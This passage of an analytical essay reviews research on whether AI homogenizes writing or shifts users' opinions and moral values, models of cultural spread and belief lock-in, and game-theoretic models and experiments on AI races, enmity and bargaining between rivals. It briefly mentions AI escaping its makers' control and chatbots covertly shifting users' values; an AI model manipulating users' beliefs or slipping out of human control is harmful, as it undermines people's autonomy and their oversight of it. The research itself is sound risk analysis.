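AI may affect how people express themselves more easily than what they believe. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. Common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals.

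The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists using cosine similarity. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. AI brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided writing, but brought Americans' writing only 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians' unaided writing.

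The change went beyond food and festivals. It also appeared in leave requests, which have little reason to mention food. A program trained to tell the two groups apart correctly identified the writer's country for 83 percent of the requests written without AI, but only 60 percent of those written with it.

These results are good evidence that one model can make two cultures' writing more alike, but weaker evidence that the writers themselves become more alike. Indian participants took about half of their text from the suggestions, so the comparison partly measures GPT-4o's style. The researchers surveyed participants' values to confirm that the two groups differed, but didn't test whether the suggestions changed those values. GPT-4o also offered Indian suggestions once a writer had supplied some Indian context, so users could overcome part of its American tilt.

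AI writing suggestions that favour one side can also change people's opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with a biased assistant. A survey afterwards found that the opinions of people who had used it had moved towards its side. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Naaman, one of the researchers behind the Indian study, told the magazine that few people realise AI is influencing them in this way.

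### Deeper values

Opinions about a policy can change while the priorities behind them stay the same. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tried to measure those priorities. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from people who wanted advice. Participants wrote advice on the first and third dilemmas on their own. Before advising on the second, most could discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a comparison group read fixed text from the same models. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about the relative importance of 19 values.

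The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or mentioning any values, but people who had talked to one still gave more weight to personal goals, such as success and status, relative to their obligations to others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations and had almost disappeared by the third dilemma. Neither participants' values nor their advice became detectably more alike at any point.

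All three chatbots were American, and all three shifted people's priorities in much the same direction. The shift may reflect their makers' individualistic culture, but the study can't show whether it does, because it included no Chinese model and no participants from outside the United States.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found longer-lasting effects when the chatbot tried to change people's minds. Fifty-three young people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated harshly and for strictness about acts they had rated mildly. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating for the harshly rated acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the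 conversations and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 with complete data on mildly rated acts, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

The study's design weakens this evidence. People who give very high or low ratings tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, and the chatbot always argued for more moderate ratings, so some of the change could have happened without it. Ratings did not change for other acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, but those ratings started near the middle of the scale on average, so they would not have revealed this drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled it out. Participants also may not have adopted new moral principles, since they rejudged the same cases they had discussed and their views on punishment did not change consistently.

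Neither experiment compared countries or followed people for more than a few weeks. There is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions and writing, but much less evidence that it changes their deeper values for a long time.

### How contact can leave a permanent boundary

Small influences could still divide populations if they affect who interacts with whom. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model of how this might happen. He wanted to know why differences persist if people become more alike when they interact.

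In the standard version, 100 people occupy fixed places on a square grid. Each has a culture made up of five features, such as language, religion or dress, and each feature has one of ten possible traits. With the traits written as digits, a person's culture might be 58290. Everyone starts with random traits, and the following steps repeat:

1. Pick a person at random, then pick one of that person's neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
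2. Count the traits they share. The probability that they interact equals the proportion they share, so two neighbours who share three of their five traits interact with probability 0.6.
3. If they interact, the first person copies one trait on which they differ. The two now share four traits, and the next time the model picks them they interact with probability 0.8.

In *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, neighbours who share no traits cannot interact unless one of them first picks up a trait of the other's by copying someone else. Once every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, nobody can change any more, and any remaining boundary becomes permanent.

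In an example from *Model 10*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the model in code, 97 of the 100 people had the culture 02696 after 100,000 steps, and three people at one edge had 86932. The two cultures differ in every position, so the three will never change. Every interaction in the model makes people more alike, yet the model can end with a division that further contact can't remove.

Axelrod found that fewer separate cultures survive when people can interact over longer distances. His *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* suggests testing the opposite case by adding a mountain range down the middle of the map, which makes contact between the two sides less likely.

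Suppose nobody can interact across the middle of the map, and each half settles on a single culture. The two halves have a one in ten chance of sharing a trait on any given feature, so the chance that they differ on all five features is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. In that case, reopening the border changes nothing. In the other 41 percent of cases, the halves share at least one trait, and contact eventually merges them.

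In the model, even a temporary separation can have permanent effects. But real populations have far more than five features, and with 20 features the chance of having nothing in common falls to 12 percent. They also don't start from random traits. Chinese and American people already share football, physics, smartphones and much else, so they are very unlikely to end up with nothing in common.

Frozen boundaries also break down if people's traits occasionally change at random, according to work cited in *Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects in Cultural Dynamics* (González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues, 2007). Other versions of the model, in which people respond to several neighbours at once, preserve diversity better. In those versions, small societies become uniform, but larger ones keep more variety.

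### Adding a common broadcaster

Millions of people can consult the same AI model, so it is more like a television channel than a neighbour. González-Avella and colleagues added such a channel to Axelrod's model by giving everyone an extra neighbour. In one version, this neighbour had the population's most common traits.

Weak broadcasts made the population more uniform, but strong ones produced more separate cultures. Someone who shares a trait with the broadcast gradually copies the rest. A neighbour who shares none can't copy it, and once the first person has copied every trait, the two have nothing in common and stop interacting. Local channels, which broadcast the most common traits in each person's neighbourhood, were better at producing uniformity than a single global channel.

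Peres and Fontanari (2009), in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, found that a broadcaster whose traits never change breaks up uniformity in a large enough population, even if people hardly ever interact with it. In *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, Peres and Fontanari (2011) explain that contact between neighbours makes people alike, and the broadcaster replaces some of that contact. When people interact only with the broadcaster, more separate cultures survive than when they also interact with neighbours.

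The result depends on the rule that people can't learn from a source they share nothing with. This rule fits television better than chatbots. Viewers can ignore a foreign channel that has nothing to do with their lives, but a chatbot can answer in the user's language and adjust to the user's situation, as GPT-4o did for Indian writers who gave it some context. Few people would share nothing with such a chatbot, so if it were widely used, it might make cultures more alike than the broadcaster in these models does.

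### One family of models or several

If one family of models serves most of the world, cultures will probably become more alike. The Indian study supports this, at least for writing. But people around the world gained access to American films, television and websites after 1981, and values still diverged. Many viewers preferred programmes from their own country or region, and there is no clear evidence that those who watched foreign programmes adopted foreign values.

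If each bloc has its own family of models, those models could instead keep populations apart by repeating each population's views back to it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this feedback might work. In its mathematical model, many people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations, with help from one AI adviser. The adviser combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats that person's own opinion. Everyone therefore becomes too confident, the adviser combines these overconfident beliefs into its next report, and the cycle repeats.

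The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and the weight each person gives to the adviser's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right answer, but if it is more than 1, the group becomes confident in a wrong one. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to lead the group to a wrong answer, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

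The condition is easy to meet in the model, but the model leaves out a lot. People in it never talk to each other or check the adviser's claims against another source. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give less weight to an opinion from a larger group, so adding users doesn't automatically push the product above 1.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of feedback, in which AI models learn from users and then influence them, in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. It also tended to turn downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one, which such feedback might explain. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of variety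 pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and a narrower range of ideas in people's messages doesn't prove that their values changed.

Their mathematical model has only one adviser. When the feedback is strong enough, the group's final belief does not depend on what is true. Two populations with separate advisers would therefore probably settle on different beliefs, each becoming more uniform in the process. This is perhaps the clearest account of how separate AI systems could drive populations apart.

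Different AI systems could push their users' values apart only if the systems were largely independent, and shared training text and distillation make that unlikely for today's models. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on how much models' answers vary, cites evidence that models from different developers give similar answers to open-ended questions. Chinese models' answers about morals are even closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. If these models influence their users' morals at all, they may push Chinese users in the same direction as American models would.

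Chinese and American models differ much more on politics than on sex, family and obedience, where the gaps between populations grew from 1981 to 2022. AI therefore seems more likely to widen disagreements about governments than to widen those gaps.

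## How hostility between rivals cuts safety in an AI race

Disagreements about governments make AI more dangerous only if they change how rivals build or use it. The best-known account of how this could happen is a short mathematical model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). The model examines how much safety a team would give up to beat its rivals to powerful AI, and it represents hostility between the teams as a number.

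### The enmity model

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its skill and resources, and picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level then matters. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70 percent chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster.

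A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

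Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and picks a safety level of s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the difference by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − D. It can therefore choose between two payoffs:

- If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s.
- If it undercuts the leader and wins, it gets just under s − D.

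Undercutting is worthwhile if s − D is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. A lower level would add risk without any benefit.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can stay ahead with complete safety if enmity is 0.2, but with a safety level of at most 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and at most 0.2 if enmity is 1, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. To check the middle case, suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. Letting it win would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the follower, but the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4. The follower never gets ahead in this model, but the leader still lowers its safety level to prevent that.

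The average risk depends on how large leads tend to be. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, small leads are more common than large ones, and a lead of D has a probability density of 2(1 − D). When enmity is e, a lead of e or more carries no risk, and a smaller lead carries a risk of 1 − D/e. Multiplying the risk by the density and integrating over leads from 0 to e gives an average disaster risk of e − e²/3. That is about 0.19 at an enmity of 0.2, 0.42 at 0.5 and 0.67 at 1.

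Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for more teams and for teams that know less. With capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these average risks:

| Enmity | Two teams, neither knows any capability | Two teams, each knows only its own | Two teams, both know both | Five teams, all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
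| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With five teams, the second-best is usually closer behind the leader, so the leader has to give up more safety to stay ahead. But if each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Adding teams can then lower the risk, provided that capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does.

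Risk is lowest when teams know nothing, even about themselves. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team without that knowledge can expect cutting corners to improve its chances of winning only slightly. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information.

The risk depends on the technology as well as the hostility. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill counts for more. For two fully informed teams at an enmity of 1, this lowers the risk from 0.67 to 0.42, as much as halving the enmity would.

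### What enmity measures

Opposed values would raise enmity by making a rival's victory look worse. Suppose people in one bloc believe that even a safe AI controlled by the other bloc would spread a way of life they find unbearable. A disaster would then seem less bad compared with losing the race, so they would accept more risk to win. If this belief raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk of disaster for two fully informed teams would rise from 0.42 to 0.67. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or "agreeing to common aims".

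In the model, every team has the same enmity, but in the two-team result only the follower's enmity affects how safely the leader develops AI. If the United States were ahead, how safely it developed AI would depend on how bad China thought an American victory would be. American hostility towards China would matter only if China took the lead.

Enmity is the gap between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and a disaster. A clash of values can change enmity, but so can anything else that changes either gap.

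Fear of domination may also drive a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how countries might enter an intense arms race if they believe the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could dominate the world. Each side may misjudge who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. None of this requires a moral disagreement, just as the United States didn't need one to stop sharing nuclear secrets with Britain.

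Figures from the economist Li Gan give an idea of how much risk this fear alone could create. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that each get 1 unit of value from surviving and 4 more from controlling powerful AI, whatever the rival's values are. If we ignore costs, a safe winner with full control gets 5 units and the loser gets 1. Losing therefore takes away 4 units, while a disaster would take away all 5. That is an enmity of 0.8, which gives a risk of 0.59 in the two-team model.

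The rivals' values also affect the risk. If the loser dislikes the winner's values so much that survival under the winner is worth only half as much to it, enmity rises to 0.9 and the risk to 0.63. If the loser instead shares the winner's values, and gets half as much from the winner's control as it would from its own, enmity falls to 0.4 and the risk to 0.35. Opposed values add little in this example because the fear of domination is already so strong. Shared values help much more, but only if a country trusts its rival to use power roughly as it would itself. Gan's figures are illustrative and not based on evidence, so the example shows only that the effect of values depends on how much fear already exists.

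Advocates of racing tend to combine concerns about values with concerns about power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and asked whether it could keep its lead over "the authoritarian powers". His argument sets free countries against authoritarian ones, but it is also about which side would have the power to subdue the other. They reply that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of winning with much less risk.

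Enmity can also fall without the rivals changing their beliefs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to give away part of their winnings. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives half its prize to good causes, and each firm regards those gifts as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Losing is then less bad relative to winning, and by the paper's formula the effective enmity falls to 0.625. For two fully informed teams, this lowers the risk from 0.67 to 0.49.

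Values still matter, because the firms have to agree on what counts as a good cause. If each thought the other's favourite charities were as bad as a disaster, the promise would not lower enmity at all. Firms that sell similar products to similar customers may find causes they both support fairly easily. Two governments with opposed ideas of a good society would have more trouble, although they could split the gains and each spend its share as it liked.

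### When both sides fear losing control

A shared fear of disaster reduces enmity between rivals. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build superintelligence differs from earlier arms races because both sides could lose control of what they build, and the AI itself might end up dominant. If leaders take this danger more seriously, disaster looks worse to them compared with winning, and their enmity falls.

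Suppose a country values winning at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 0.5. If it comes to see the disaster as far worse, at −4, its enmity falls to 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1, even though its opinion of the rival hasn't changed. The average risk for two fully informed teams then falls from 0.42 to about 0.10. Two blocs with very different values could therefore race more carefully than two similar countries that didn't believe in the danger.

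Fear of an AI disaster could even make both sides want to stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AI whatever the other does, so both build. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. Which game the rivals are playing depends on how likely the winner's AI is to cause a disaster and how bad that disaster would be compared with the benefits of winning.

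If a disaster would be as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a country that pauses can't lose to a rival that also pauses.

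But hostility still affects how sure a country has to be that its rival will pause. Suppose that if anyone builds AI, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race without a disaster is no worse than nobody building AI, a country should pause once it is about 29 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be about 71 percent sure. Rivals that hate or fear each other can therefore be in a stag hunt and still race, because neither trusts the other enough to pause.

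The post also assumes that a race doesn't make the winner's AI more dangerous. In the enmity model a race does, which gives both sides another reason to prefer a pause.

### When rivals hold back for their own sake

In the enmity model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can watch one another and change speed, which may allow them to hold back without trusting or liking each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch and respond to each other in this way. The firms care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

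At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 for advancing its capability, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below 1. A disaster is possible only when at least one firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. It can then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount.

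The result depends on the risk. For example, let a firm's own progress raise its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lower them at a rate of 1. Let safety advance at half the top speed, and let the risk be constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Then:

- If disasters arrive at a rate below 0.5, firms race, and in the main version of the model no stable outcome keeps them level with safety for good.
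- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and "pacing", in which firms advance no faster than safety, can both be stable.
- Above 1, pacing can still be stable, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed can't, since either firm would gain by slowing down for a while.

In the middle range, two firms that start level would both earn more by pacing, but each will do so only if it expects the other to respond by holding back. Hostility could make this less likely even if it didn't change the payoffs, because a government that despises its rival may be less willing to believe that the rival will hold back.

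In this model, more direct rivalry can make pacing easier to sustain. If a rival's progress lowered profits at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1, pacing could be stable at a risk of only 0.25. When two firms advance together, each one's progress cancels most of the benefit of the other's, so they gain less from racing and can give it up more easily. In the enmity model, greater harm from a rival's success always means less safety. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond if a rival speeds up, while the teams in the enmity model choose only once.

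The two models also differ on whether it helps to know about a rival's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability usually makes matters worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's, hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing may survive only if firms find out about each other's progress quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the time this takes. Their conclusion is probably the better guide for governments that watch each other for years, while Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion is probably better for a final sprint that leaves no time to respond.

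### How much of a race needs no hostility

In other models from 2026, dangerous races also arise between rivals who don't disagree about values. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market is large enough, firms race towards AI as capable as people even though they expect to be worse off if they reach it. They also find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

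Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of competition with a model in which three AI companies compete for a commercial prize and a disaster at any of them would destroy the value of all three. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three to maximise their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

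The companies race because each ignores two thirds of the danger it adds, and because arriving early improves its chance of winning the prize. Gan finds that a racing company would delay one more month only if this reduced the danger by 33 times as much as the common rule requires. The prize accounts for most of this difference, and nobody in the model cares who else wins it or what they believe.

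One company can't reduce the risk much on its own. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. More safety work also helps less than we might expect, because companies respond by racing faster. When Gan raises every company's safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to slow the race little.

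The figures of 18 months and 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so we can't use the model to estimate how dangerous the real race is. If the starting risk were 25 percent, the common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent, and the prize would account for less of the difference.

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to pause. Each wants control of powerful AI for itself, and Gan assumes that each would gain most by advancing in secret while the other kept its word. Monitoring deters cheating only if the country that detects it has time to respond. That time shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which a cheating country could use to catch up faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but one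 that cheats two years later needs less than six months.

If survival is valued at 1 and control at 4, monitoring is worth its cost for about 19 months, after which the pause is no longer worth keeping. By Gan's formulas, raising only the value of control, from 4 to 6, would shorten this to about 12 months. Opposed values could have this effect if they made each country more determined to be the one in control, but so could fear of the other's power. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the original 19 months to almost 32, even if neither country changed its view of the other.

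### Race games with people and language models

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple AI race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, and whoever was in front when it ended won a large prize. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

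Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The rival's last move mattered more. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after they didn't find the effects they had planned to test, so the findings need confirmation.

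The players knew nothing about their rivals' values, so the experiment is some evidence that competition alone can make people less careful, but it is little evidence of whether hostility makes them even less careful. A setback also harmed only the winner who had taken the risks. People might be more careful, or less, if their choices could cause a disaster for both sides.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and added races with up to five players. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could still respond very differently to a rival's moves or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

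It is hard to know how much of the models' behavior was strategic. Pham and colleagues first tested whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recite the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Describing the same game differently could also change a model's later choices. The results are therefore weak evidence of how AI systems would act if governments relied on them in a real race.

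Some prompts came closer to testing hostility by describing a company's executive as believing either that rivals do better when they all hold back or that they can gain only at one another's expense. In the larger races, the link between a model's position and its unsafe choices could vary with the executive's description and between models. But the descriptions covered only how competition works, not what a rival would do after winning, which is the part of the enmity model that involves opposed values. An experiment could test that part directly by having the winner donate the prize to a cause the loser either supports or detests.

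## When different values prevent a bargain

Rivals in a race can also negotiate, and different values sometimes help them reach a deal. If two sides care most about different things, each can concede what matters less to it in return for what matters more.

### Trades between people who disagree

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul eats meat and thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries. Victoria offers to give 1 percent of her income to the same cause if Paul stops eating meat. He agrees, and each thinks the world is better for it, although neither has changed the other's mind.

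Trade can work even between people who want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, two colleagues each plan to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. Two governments that spend heavily on countering each other's influence abroad could in principle make a similar deal.

Suppose two blocs are negotiating a common standard for chatbots that operate in both. They disagree about what a chatbot may say about politics and about religion. These invented numbers show how much each bloc gains by getting its way:

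| Issue | Gain to bloc A | Gain to bloc B |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8 | 2 |
| Religion | 2 | 8 |

If they meet halfway on both issues, each bloc gets 5 points. If A decides the rules on politics and B decides the rules on religion, each gets 8. But if B had the same priorities as A, the two blocs would have only 10 points to share, however they divided the issues. In this example, the difference in their priorities lets them gain 6 more points in total.

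The calculation assumes that each bloc can accept losing on one issue. Ord notes that some people follow moral rules they won't break, whatever they are offered, though such rules still allow many trades.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, and she could check on this or ask him to put down a deposit. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which she can't verify by inspection. Similarly, a government could sell a promise not to build an AI system when it had already decided not to build it. Ord expects this problem to be smallest between friends and people of known character, so it would probably be larger between hostile blocs.

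### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines why two sides go to war when war is costly and both would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting.

Suppose two equal sides contest a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side. Any split that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if a side would win with probability p, the range runs from p minus its own cost to p plus its rival's cost. The range exists whatever the two sides think of each other, as long as fighting costs something and neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

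Opposed values can narrow the bargaining range, because Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to what is at stake. If each side sees its rival's victory as twice as bad, much as it would with greater enmity in a race, the cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55. The two sides then have less room for mistakes, but they can still reach a deal.

Two sides can miss a bargain because they disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects 0.6 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining its battle plan would have spoiled the plan.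 An AI developer with a hidden lead might have the same difficulty convincing its rivals.

A side may also misjudge how strongly its rival wants to avoid fighting. Suppose it can make one final demand and doesn't know whether the rival rates the harm of fighting at 0.1 or 0.3. The rival will accept a demand for 0.6 in either case, but will accept 0.8 only if it rates the harm at 0.3. If the higher rating is more than 50 percent likely, the side gains more on average by demanding 0.8, even though doing so risks a fight.

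Asking a rival what it would fight for doesn't help, because the rival gains by exaggerating its resolve. In July 1914, a German minister dismissed Russia's expected warnings over Serbia as "some blustering". Different values probably make it harder to guess what a foreign government would fight for, since its priorities may look strange from outside, but they don't create the incentive to bluff.

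### Promises and goods that can't be divided

Even rivals who know everything about each other may fail to agree if one is growing stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of the next ten years, and the rising side's chance of winning a fight will grow from 50 percent now to 90 percent next year. For the declining side, fighting now is worth 5, minus 0.1 for losses in the fight, or 4.9. If it waits, its rival can give it at most 1 this year. From next year, the rival need offer only what fighting would then be worth to the declining side, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 over the remaining nine years. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.8, less than the 4.9 from fighting now.

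The rising rival would promise the declining side a better share to avoid a fight now, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was strong. So even if the declining side doesn't expect an attack, it fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, argues that this kind of problem could lead to war as one state comes close to building superintelligence.

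Promises can also fail because striking first gives an advantage. Suppose each side would win 65 percent of the time by attacking first and 35 percent by waiting, and needs at least 55 percent of the prize to leave the other alone. Together they need 110 percent, so under any split at least one side would have reason to attack, and neither can trust a promise of peace.

Power causes both problems, and the rivals in Fearon's account understand each other's motives perfectly. Still, as in a race, the declining side has less to fear from a rival that shares its values. The rising side can also give away some of its new strength, which for AI might mean sharing computing power or access to its best models.

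The last obstacle in Fearon's account is a prize that the sides can't divide, such as a throne. He doubts that many disputes are like this, because governments can add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem in disputes over indivisible goods is that the sides can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose fighting is worth 0.4 to each side and a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5. Both sides prefer the toss beforehand, but the loser gets nothing and would then do better to fight.

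Values can do more damage here because they can rule out the usual ways of dividing what is in dispute. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should be king of Spain. The rival candidates could have taken turns on the throne, but, as Fearon points out, this would have broken so many conventions that no government could have won support for it at home.

Offering money can make a bargain harder to reach. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues described hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Among people who treated the disputed issue as sacred, adding money to a deal increased support for violent opposition. That support fell when the other side made a symbolic concession by giving up something it held sacred. Two sides whose values look incompatible when one offers money may therefore still be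 able to agree on a different offer.

### Two ideas of a fair share

In Fearon's model, rivals turn down a deal only if they expect to do better by fighting. Real governments may also turn one down because they think it unfair. In the original example, any split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 beats fighting. But if one side won't accept less than 0.6 and the other won't accept less than 0.5, they need 1.1 in total and there is only 1 to divide, so they fight and get 0.4 each.

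Countries that disagree about what is fair may all be sincere. In a treaty to share out computing power, a small country might want equal shares, a populous one might want shares in proportion to population, and a rich one might want to keep the existing proportions. Each of these principles is respectable and also suits the country proposing it.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied the same problem in AI agents that had trained separately and then had to cooperate. One of their games works like this:

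| Choices | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Different choices | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants the largest total chooses B. One that wants to help the worse-off player as much as possible chooses S. Each has a good reason, but if they meet and neither gives way, both get nothing.

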